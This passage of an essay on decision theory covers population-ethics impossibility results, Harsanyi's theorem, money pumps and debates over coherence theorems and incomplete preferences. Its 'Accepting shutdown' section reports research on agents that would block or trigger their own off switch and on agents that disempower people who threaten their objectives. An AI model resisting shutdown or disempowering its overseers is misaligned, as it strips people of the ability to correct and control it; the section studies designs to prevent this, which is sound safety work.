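Accepting it doesn't end the difficulty, however. Thomas also reconstructs a theorem with a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a population of excellent lives is worse than some population that contains any number of terrible lives along with a vast number barely worth living. To avoid this too, we would have to give up Egalitarian Dominance, Dominance Addition, or one of two conditions on how far small losses to some people can outweigh gains to many others. Arrhenius's later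 theorem in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) likewise replaces Quality with a weaker condition, so that people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can't dismiss it. (Thomas found a mistake in one of Arrhenius's proofs and could repair it only by weakening the conclusion slightly.)

The other rankings have problems of their own. With a critical level of 10, adding ten people at a welfare of 5 lowers the score by 50, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 20. So on this ranking, it is better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than ten whose lives are worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by their best-off member would let everybody else suffer to make that person slightly happier.

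Arrhenius and Campbell, in *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, see only three responses to such theorems: abandon a condition, become a moral skeptic, or explain the theorems away. They find none of these easy. Eckersley's more political objection is that it would be irresponsible at present to build the rejection of a particular condition into a powerful system, given how uncertain we are and how little people agree.

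This is a good reason not to let a programmer settle population ethics on everyone's behalf. But somebody who builds a partial order also has to choose which comparisons to leave open. In the example with two functions, the system settles Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance but leaves Quality undecided, and a supporter of Quality could fairly complain. The advantage of a partial order is that it settles fewer disputed comparisons. That may be enough in practice if the main theories happen to agree. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that they all favor the same climate policy, in which case a system that requires unanimity could still act.

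### Harsanyi's sum and what it adds up

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the VNM axioms could tell us much more about which function to choose. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered a fixed group of people whose preferences all satisfy the axioms, and a social ranking of lotteries that satisfies them too. He added one link between them: if every member of the group is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well. It follows that the social utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

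W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The link makes society's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two lotteries, and the same is true for society. Any rule for combining the members' expected utilities that always preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and everyone else is indifferent, the weights can all be positive.

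Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s to reading this as a proof of utilitarianism from very weak assumptions, because the numbers in the sum represent preferences over lotteries and needn't measure welfare. Suppose we have an independent measure of welfare, and two people are so cautious that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 + 0 = 10 for welfares of 100 and 0, and 6 + 6 = 12 for welfares of 36 and 36. The sum ranks the equal outcome higher, but a traditional utilitarian would choose the unequal one because its total welfare is 100 rather than 72.

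John Weymark developed the objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991), arguing that even the addition depends on how we choose to represent people's preferences. Suppose we score each lottery for each person by 2 raised to the power of its expected utility. These scores rank lotteries exactly as the person does. When the weights are equal, the product of the new scores ranks social options the same way as the sum of expected utilities. We therefore can't tell from the preferences alone whether society is adding or multiplying.

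Defenders of Harsanyi can question the independent measure of welfare. The cautious person in the example is indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0. Perhaps this shows that going from 0 to 25 does her as much good as going from 25 to 100, and that we measured her welfare wrongly. Broome has argued that we may have no better way to say how much good something does a person than by how it weighs against other goods under uncertainty. If so, Harsanyi's sum does add up welfare. But someone can accept all the axioms and still reject this view of what welfare is.

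Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the weights either. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same, so we need some other way to compare her with Ben. The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people, so it doesn't rank A against Z. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a ranking by expected total welfare when the number of people varies. Its basic principle is that one prospect is better than another if it is better for somebody who is sure to exist and worse for nobody, which doesn't require comparing existence with non-existence. The derivation gives us a reason to give up Quality or, if we are more confident of Quality, to reject one of the premises.

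### Accepting shutdown

Eckersley suspects that certainty about what is best is itself dangerous. He conjectures that a powerful agent with a certain and open-ended objective will nearly always try to disable or disempower others, while an agent with an uncertain objective will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the exception is large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten almost any objective it might have.

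Nate Soares and colleagues turned this worry into a design problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 4 from shutting down on command. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If we raise the 4 to 12, it has a reason to press the button itself. If we make the two values equal, it would let the button break whenever protecting it took any effort. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements.

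Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) generalized the difficulty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon summarize two of its results in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The first is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. The second is that an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The results concern agents that understand the button, can influence it and act on their preferences.

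Completeness makes the second result hard to escape. Suppose a robot is indifferent between being shut down and doing a good job, and between being shut down and doing a poor one. By transitivity, it is indifferent between doing a good job and doing a poor one, which makes it useless. A preferential gap like Clara's avoids this, because the robot can prefer the good job to the poor one and still have no preference between either and being shut down. Thornley has proposed training agents to have gaps of this kind.

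Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe systems need uncertainty about what people want, room for incomplete preferences, and what they call non-Archimedean utilities, which violate continuity. They assume that a robot aims only to satisfy a human's preferences, learns those preferences by Bayesian reasoning, and chooses by expected utility or an extension of it. They adopt this utilitarian framework without endorsing it.

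The argument for uncertainty uses a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who may stop it. Suppose the human judges correctly 90% of the time, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot is sure its plan is worth 10 to her, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 9, so it won't defer. If it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, acting is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 4, so it defers.

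Incompleteness matters here because developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers and don't let people say that the answers are incomparable. A person who finds them incomparable may choose one today and the other tomorrow. This makes her look error-prone, and a robot that is certain of her utilities then has no reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can report incomparability and makes no errors, no other option is better than deferring by all of her utility functions. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may pick another option that isn't worse either.

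The case against continuity starts from three demands that Benavoli and colleagues place on a robot. It must never block a shutdown it has been told to accept, never cause one it hasn't been told to accept, and rank tasks independently of shutdown. For a finite set of options, a utility function can meet all three demands by adding a bonus for obeying the current instruction to the value of the task. If every task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough.

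The bonus fails when there are enough tasks. Three tasks could be worth 30, which is more than the bonus of 11, and no finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, since it couldn't tell infinity plus 3 from infinity plus 5. So Benavoli and colleagues make the preferences lexicographic, like Grace's, with obedience first and tasks second. This is necessary only if the total value of the tasks has no limit. If all the tasks the robot will ever do are worth at most 1,000 together, a bonus of 1,001 works, and the preferences can stay continuous.

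Risk makes the choice between these designs harder. With a bonus of 11, the robot would accept a 40% chance of failing to shut down to gain 5 on its task, because the expected loss is only 4.4. A lexicographic robot would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance, however large the gain. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this problem for rules such as "do not kill", which might forbid the robot to drive at all, and think that shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear. But almost anything a robot does could slightly change the chance that its off switch works, so the task would affect a lexicographic robot's choices about as rarely as money affects Grace's.

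## Whether agents that break the axioms can be made to lose for certain

Suppose Felix prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a banana, and a banana to an apple. He can pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with the fruit he started with. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent's preferences allow but that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Money pumps are the main argument for obeying the VNM axioms. The argument appeals even to people who don't find the axioms self-evident, because anyone can see that Felix has lost three cents for nothing.

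The first published money pump, from 1955, involves a dean and a job candidate. The candidate cares more about rank when salaries are close and more about salary when they are far apart. He therefore prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back to his first contract and has lost $60. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story but doesn't find it convincing as it stands. The candidate doesn't know what the dean will offer next, and losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with your preferences.

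Suppose that Felix has a banana and knows that he will be offered an orange, then an apple, then a banana, at a cent each. He can use backward induction, which means predicting his last choice first and working back. If he bought the apple, he would then pay for the banana, and he would rather have the orange than end up with a banana. So he buys the orange and stops. He has spent one cent on a fruit he prefers to the banana, which is no loss.

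A different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, catches him even when he looks ahead. Felix has an apple, and he can pay a cent to keep it and end the trading. If he doesn't pay, we offer him an orange for the apple, and if he refuses that, we offer him a banana. He would accept the banana at the last stage. At the second stage he is therefore really choosing between an orange and a banana, and he would take the orange. So at the first stage he is choosing between an orange and an apple that costs him a cent, and he pays the cent. Yet he could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers. (We have to assume that he prefers the apple to the orange by more than a cent, and that he isn't allowed to redescribe the cycle away.)

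*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Felix could consider all his possible choices together instead of treating each one as his last. He would then see that refusing everything gets him a free apple. But to carry out this plan, he has to turn down the banana at the last stage, even though he prefers it to the apple. Gustafsson assumes that he won't, because of a principle called Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what the agent passed up earlier. Felix can escape the pump only by rejecting this principle and acting against one of his preferences.

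### The theorems and the claim

Cycles are only one way to break the axioms, but in 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that an agent is vulnerable to losing resources for nothing unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who wastes a lot of money on taxis. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the claim, arguing that a family of "coherence theorems" shows that any agent we can't represent this way is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, a plan worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If he is right and advanced AI systems avoid such plans, then they maximize expected utility.

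Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem says this. He went through the results that people usually cite.

- *The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* links the four axioms to the existence of a utility function.
- *Savage's theorem* is similar, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.
- *The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem* is another representation theorem, which starts from preferences between propositions.
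- *Dutch book arguments* show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, someone can offer it bets that guarantee a loss.
- *Cox's theorem* says that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities.
- *The complete class theorem* says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out none of the possible circumstances.

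Only Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem are about sure losses or dominated policies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose anything.

Some readers thought Thornley's title misleading, since these results are theorems and do concern coherence. One said the same reasoning would justify a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", because Arrow's theorem about voting rests on assumptions that people can reject. Another proved a small theorem about agents that have a definite price for moving from any situation to any other and never lose money overall on a round trip. If such an agent would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, it would not pay to move from z back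 to x. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which builds in completeness.

Thornley doesn't mind how others use the word "theorem", as long as nobody claims there is a theorem that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. His critics mostly granted this, and said that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. That defense is fair when the missing condition is a technicality, but here it is completeness, the axiom that Aumann and many others found hardest to accept.

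In the comments, Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing step. To establish transitivity, he would charge the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle. To establish completeness, he would wait until the agent had no preference between two goods and then swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He would then use the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. As Thornley replied, the first part rules out only cycles, and transitivity requires more than that. The second part needs a money pump that works on preferential gaps.

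### A pump for preferential gaps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 how an agent with a preferential gap could lose money. Suppose Clara has a preferential gap between an egg and an album. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and she knows in advance what we will offer her. We first offer her the album in exchange for both. She doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so she may accept. We then offer her the egg alone in exchange for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she may accept again. She ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although she could have kept both.

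Clara may lose the dollar, but her preferences don't require her to, because she could refuse either swap without acting against any of them. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and admits it would be a poor way to make money, since she might stop after the first swap and keep the album.

To strengthen the argument, Gustafsson asks which of Clara's two swaps was the mistake. He argues that the swaps were irrational taken together, and that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second swap wasn't irrational, because by then Clara could no longer keep both the egg and the dollar, and she didn't prefer the album to the egg, so the first swap must have been. Whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what she does next, so it is irrational even if she would have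 kept the album. Gustafsson concludes that Clara must refuse any offer that could lead her to something worse than what she has now, unless it could also lead to something better.

This precaution protects her from Chang's pump but exposes her to another. Suppose she has the egg and two dollars, and knows that we will make the following offers until she accepts one.

1. She can pay one dollar to end the trading and keep the egg and the other dollar.
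2. She can pay both dollars to end the trading and keep the egg.
3. She can exchange everything for the album and one dollar.
4. She can exchange everything for the album alone.

We work backward again. At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might take the album or keep what she has. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with only the album when she could have had the album and a dollar, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album and a dollar, so precaution requires her to accept. At the second offer her choice is between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with only the egg, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg and one dollar, so precaution requires her to pay the dollar. She ends up with the egg and one dollar, though she could have kept the egg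 and both dollars by refusing every offer. This time each step follows from her preferences and the rule.

A commenter on Thornley's post thought that the rule treats a preferential gap as if it were indifference. Clara isn't indifferent between the album with a dollar and the egg with two. If she were, even a tiny risk of ending up with the album alone would be a reason to accept the third offer. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she would take the album at the fourth offer, and count each dollar as 0.1 on both of the functions that represent her preferences. Refusing the third offer is then worth 6.178 on the first function and 4.218 on the second, while accepting is worth 4.1 and 6.1. Accepting is better on only the second function, so she has no preference for it. On these numbers, she would prefer to accept only if the chance of her taking the album were above about 95%. Gustafsson's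 rule therefore requires more caution than Clara's own preferences do.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley's solution lets Clara remember her earlier choices. Her policy is never to choose an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. In Chang's pump, once she has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to exchange the album for the egg alone. In Gustafsson's longer pump, if she turns down the album with a dollar, she won't take the album without one. She can therefore refuse the first two offers without risk.

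Following the policy never requires her to act against a preference. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B, so she must take C. If she preferred B to C, she would also prefer A to C by transitivity, and both remaining options would be worse than A. She would have foreseen this and chosen A. So she doesn't prefer B to C, and taking C doesn't go against her preferences. Felix has no such policy available, because when he refuses the banana he gives up something he prefers.

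The proof assumes that Clara's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what she will be offered, and that she can reason by backward induction. Thornley says that if she lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability, we can blame her losses on that rather than on her preferences. Similarly, someone who fails to buy the winning lottery ticket has missed a better option but has no reason to change her preferences.

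The policy needs amending to handle risk. Suppose Clara turns down $10 for a coin toss that pays $100 on heads, and it lands tails. If she is then offered $9, under the policy as stated she must refuse it, because she prefers the $10 she turned down. When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice, which allows Clara to take the $9. She ends up with less than she could have had, but the cause is bad luck and not a dominated plan.

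Gustafsson would say that Clara commits the sunk-cost fallacy. When she decides whether to exchange the album for the egg, the dollar is already gone, so it shouldn't affect her choice. But the fallacy usually harms people by making them stick with something they no longer prefer, and Clara doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She has to choose somehow, and choosing based on what she remembers protects her dollar, while tossing a coin might not. Even if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent would ignore the past, it wouldn't follow that a capable AI system will ignore it, as the argument about AI requires.

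Transitivity also needs a separate defense once preferences can have gaps. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but has a preferential gap between tea and milk. We let her choose tea or milk. If she takes milk, she can pay a cent to exchange it for coffee and another to exchange the coffee for tea. She foresees that she would make both exchanges, so if she took milk, she would end up with tea but have spent two cents. She therefore chooses tea at once, even if we charge her a cent for it. Without the later offers, she might have taken the milk, so she is in effect paying us not to give her more options. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, but the person never ends up with something worse than another option she could have had. Avoiding dominated strategies is therefore a weaker requirement than many people want from a theory of rational choice.

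### Vetoes and contracts

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, had earlier suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something you prefer to what you have. An agent that follows it behaves like a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. Clara would be a committee of two, with one member for each of her utility functions. She would refuse the first swap in Chang's pump and keep her dollar.

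The rule fails when the later offer is better than what the agent started with. Suppose Clara has the egg. We offer her the album in exchange for it, and would then give her the egg and a dollar in exchange for the album. The member who favors the egg vetoes the first trade, so Clara never gets the dollar. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew Wentworth's earlier claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy.

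Their example is two people sharing a pizza, each of whom can veto a change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can exchange it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agree in advance to give up those vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's rises from 2 to 2.5.

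The agreement works because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and gives them pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If they started with anchovy twice as often as with mushroom, David could toss a coin beforehand to decide whether to give up his veto, and the chance of anchovy would again stay the same. Once both have given up their vetoes, they have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has the same reason to fill them. They present the argument as a sketch and note that it becomes more complicated if the members disagree about which trades are likely.

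Thornley replied that the veto was at fault, not the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. When Clara knows that the album will lead to an offer of the egg and a dollar, she makes the first trade, because keeping the egg alone is worse on both of her utility functions than ending up with the egg and a dollar. She still has no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, and may finish with either.

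Wentworth objected that she has to know which trades are coming. In the pizza example, John and David may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as part of a lottery, and follow the rule for lotteries. If it has no idea that the offer might come, it won't notice that it has missed anything, and so won't be moved to change its preferences. This answers the claim that agents will complete their own preferences in order to avoid losses. It doesn't answer Wentworth and Lorell's other suggestion, that a designer who knows which trades are common could build an agent that does better with complete preferences. (Whether training would do this is a separate question.)

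Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose Clara can't see ahead and chooses the egg over the album with probability p. Half the time, she could later have exchanged the album for the egg and a dollar. The other half, she could have exchanged the egg for the album and a dollar. She misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so making her always choose the egg, or always the album, would not help. To help, the designer has to know that one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

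### Whether the policy completes Clara's preferences

Petersen turned Thornley's idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent picks a plan that is acceptable now and that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. He proves that the rule neither forces nor allows an agent to make choices that lead to a sure loss. The proofs don't require transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference.

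The theorems cover more than one way of planning. An agent may choose the plan that looks best at each point without predicting whether it will stick to it, or it may predict its later choices and take them into account. When there is risk, Petersen's result for agents of the first kind assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Agents that predict their later choices don't need this assumption. (An agent that simply carries out its original plan is safe without any special proof.)

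Several commenters objected that an agent that avoids losses this way behaves as if its preferences were complete, and that decision theory is about behavior. Suppose Clara gives up the egg and a dollar for the album and then refuses the egg. An observer could say that she values the album more. The longer she trades, the more choices her memory rules out, and the more she looks like a utility maximizer.

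Thornley conceded part of this. After enough varied choices, such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though it may take a very long time to make those choices or never make them. A single choice is not enough. If Clara has turned down the album in favor of the egg, she must from then on act as if she preferred the egg to a slightly damaged album, but she can still lack a preference between the egg and the undamaged album, and between the egg and the album with a dollar.

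Petersen has a different answer when the agent knows in advance what choices it may face. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water and sets off toward one of them. Once we see which way the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred that option when it set off. Petersen also considers an agent that doesn't know what choices are coming. He proves, for cases without chance events, that its preferences are never filled in if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much its preferences can be filled in.

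One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the completion to the beginning. The reply is partly right, because Clara could avoid every dominated plan by tossing a coin once to choose between her two utility functions and maximizing that one from then on. A single utility function would then fit everything she does after the toss. But if a thousand copies of Clara chose between the egg and the album, about half would take each, and adding a dollar to the egg would not change the proportions. If the copies were indifferent utility maximizers, all of them would take the egg once it came with a dollar. So her gap would show up in the copies' choices taken together, though not in the choices of any one copy.

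Wentworth and Lorell defend the behavioral view in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). They consider an agent that moves between states of the world for a fixed number of steps. Nothing happens by chance, the agent's choice depends only on the time and the current state, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all the final states have equal value. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in a chain.

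Imagine a robot that can move to any room of a house at any step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying there is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the garage, which it could have reached. If it starts in the garage, the same argument shows that the garage must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. So all the rooms must have the same value. The proof needs no trades and no exploiter, and it gives a good answer to the objection that every policy maximizes something. If the robot could also earn points along the way, we could give it points for staying still, as we did with the robot that twitches, and the theorem would fail.

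However, the theorem doesn't show that the robot loses anything. If it has a preferential gap between every pair of rooms, it prefers no other room to the one it stays in. The theorem shows only that we can't describe its choices as pursuing a single ranking in which some rooms are better than others. The theorem also doesn't rule out Thornley's policy, which requires the agent to remember what it turned down. It covers only agents whose choices depend on just the time and the current state, and they have no such memory unless the state includes a record. Wentworth and Lorell expect their conclusion to hold in more realistic settings, but they say the proof fails when the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

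### Independence and changes of mind

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they don't apply to Clara. He finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump for continuity, so Grace, who puts lives before money, is fairly safe. But many people who break independence have complete preferences, including Buchak's agent, who makes the Allais choices. We can make her lose money for certain by letting her choose after part of the draw.

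In the draw from a hundred tickets, the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are again 0, 1 and 2, and she again squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. We first announce whether the winning ticket is numbered 12 to 100. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it isn't, she can take $1 million or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Before the announcement, she values the plan of taking the million (lottery A) at 1 and the plan of taking the gamble (lottery B) at 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But once she knows that the ticket is among the first eleven, she values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it to the million.

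She is dynamically inconsistent, which means that when the time comes, she no longer wants to carry out the plan she preferred at the start. If she foresees this, she will pay to prevent it. Suppose that before the announcement we offer her $999,000 for certain, and that this has a utility of 0.999. She accepts because she knows that otherwise she will end up with lottery B. But if she had declined our offer and then taken the million, she would have had it whichever ticket won, so she has lost $1,000 for certain.

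This can't happen to an expected utility maximizer, because

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11 · [u($1m) − EU(gamble)],

where the gamble is the ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. The two sides always have the same sign, so an agent who prefers A to B before the announcement also prefers the million to the gamble after it.

The economist Peter Hammond concluded in 1988 that agents should obey independence. He held that at each point an agent should consider only the consequences that are still possible, and should reach the same consequences whether it makes all its decisions at the start or one at a time. An agent that meets both conditions satisfies independence. Buchak's agent can object that the first condition assumes most of what Hammond wants to prove.

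Mark Machina, also an economist, rejected that condition in 1989. He argued that an agent who cares about a lottery as a whole should keep taking into account the risks she has already run. When Buchak's agent learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, she should remember that she had an 89% chance of a million from the other tickets. She is still comparing A with B, so she still prefers the million and has no reason to pay us $1,000. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child asks for another, since the mother prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat. The mother can reasonably refuse, because both children have had their chance.

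Gustafsson thinks Machina shows that the value of an agent's present options can depend on her earlier choices, but not that it can depend on options she could have chosen but didn't. This objection seems to count more against Clara's policy than against the mother, who looks back at a toss that took place. But Machina's proposal has a practical drawback. Two people with the same tastes and the same options may have to choose differently because they ran different risks earlier, and someone who has forgotten which risks she ran can't work out what to do.

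The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that agents should be resolute, choosing the best plan at the start and then sticking to it. A resolute agent takes the million because she planned to, even if she would now prefer the gamble. This saves her $1,000, and the ability to keep to a plan can be worth far more. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he expects to be paid once they reach town. If the man considers only what still lies ahead, he won't pay once he is safe, and a driver who can tell this will leave him behind. But the resolute agent has to explain why she should stick to her plan after the announcement, when she prefers the gamble. Clara doesn't have this problem, because refusing to give up the album for the egg doesn't go against any preference of hers.

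## Which utility functions survive lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

If every lottery they face has finitely many outcomes, expected utility maximizers avoid the trap that costs Buchak's agent $1,000. In that case, as Dot showed, any assignment of numbers to outcomes also gives preferences that satisfy all four axioms. When a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes, both claims hold only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that one number is above all its utilities and another is below them all, or if we exclude some lotteries.

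### A ticket worth more than any of its prizes

Suppose Lin values each dollar as much as the last, so that her utility is just the number of dollars she gets, however large. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss she gets $2, if it takes two she gets $4, if it takes three she gets $8, and in general she gets 2ⁿ dollars if it takes n. The chance that it takes n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so her expected utility is

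½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg lottery, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Few people would pay more than $20 for a ticket, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024).

Bernoulli's answer was his logarithmic utility function. With logarithms to base 2, the prizes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the ticket has an expected utility of 2, the same as a sure $4. But if we raise the nth prize to 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, the utilities become 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. We can raise the prizes to get the same result for any utility function that has no upper limit, so we should think of the prizes as amounts of utility. For Lin, a dollar is one unit of utility.

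Lin prefers the ticket to any sum of money. If we cancelled all the prizes after the nth toss, she would have a finite lottery worth exactly n dollars. The full ticket never pays less than this lottery and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars for every n. Since she prefers the ticket to $3 and $3 to $2, continuity requires some mixture of the ticket and $2 to be exactly as good as $3. Her preferences violate this, because even a one-in-a-million chance of the ticket, with $2 otherwise, is better than $3. The first ten million tosses alone add $10 to its expected value.

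### Two tickets with the same chances

Lin could give up continuity, as Grace did, and keep the other axioms. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that she would still be in trouble. Ordinary independence implies that if we improve some of a lottery's finitely many branches and worsen none, we improve the lottery. Countable independence extends this to infinitely many branches. If Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i, then

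p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + p₃X₃ + … ≽ p₁Y₁ + p₂Y₂ + p₃Y₃ + …,

and the preference is strict if Xᵢ ≻ Yᵢ for some branch with a positive probability.

Suppose Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, A, and someone else has another, B, which depends on a different coin.

1. B always pays a finite sum, and Lin prefers A to every finite sum.
2. B is a mixture of its prizes: a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, and so on.
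3. A is a mixture with the same weights. B's coin has no effect on A, so A is a half chance of A, a quarter chance of A, and so on.
4. In every branch, Lin prefers A to the prize from B. By countable independence, she therefore prefers A to B.
5. But A and B offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are the same lottery, and Lin prefers it to itself.

Since nobody can do that, Lin must violate countable independence, and this can cost her money. Suppose B's owner offers to trade her B plus $100 for A, and the trip costs $50. She thinks the two tickets are equally good, so she sets out. When she arrives, she learns that B paid $16. She won't give up A for $116, so she goes home with A, having lost $50. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. She can also lose money if she foresees such changes of mind. Suppose we will tell her what A pays and then let her pay $100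 to swap it for B. She knows she will want to swap whatever she hears, but for now she thinks the swap is a bad deal. So she will pay $50 to avoid hearing the news, even though she could hear it and keep A for free.

Russell and Isaacs conclude that anyone who accepts ordinary independence because breaking it leads to dominated strategies should accept the countable version for the same reason. Some philosophers reply that rational agents may choose dominated strategies when infinities are involved, because sometimes every available strategy is dominated by another. This reply doesn't apply to Lin, because she could have stayed at home, and no other strategy dominates staying at home. She could follow McClennen and stick to her original plan, but then she has to give up a ticket she prefers to the money and prize she gets for it.

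### Christiano's impossibility result

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proved in 2022 that a conflict of this kind arises even without utility functions. He showed that no relation of strict preference, even an incomplete or intransitive one, meets all three of these conditions.

- *Antisymmetry.* The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Unbounded Utilities.* There are a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. In terms of preferences, the agent would rather have an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome in the series than have the present one for certain. She also prefers an even chance of X₀ or X₁ to X₀.
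- *Dominance.* If we replace every lottery in an infinite mixture with one that the agent prefers, she prefers the new mixture.

To see the conflict, take the mixture

M = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

and replace each outcome with an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome. The agent prefers every replacement, so by Dominance she prefers the new mixture. But in the new mixture the chance of X₀ is half of the total, or ½. The chance of X₁ is half of the old chance of X₀, or ¼, and the chance of X₂ is half of the old chance of X₁, or ⅛. The new mixture is M again, so the agent prefers M to M.

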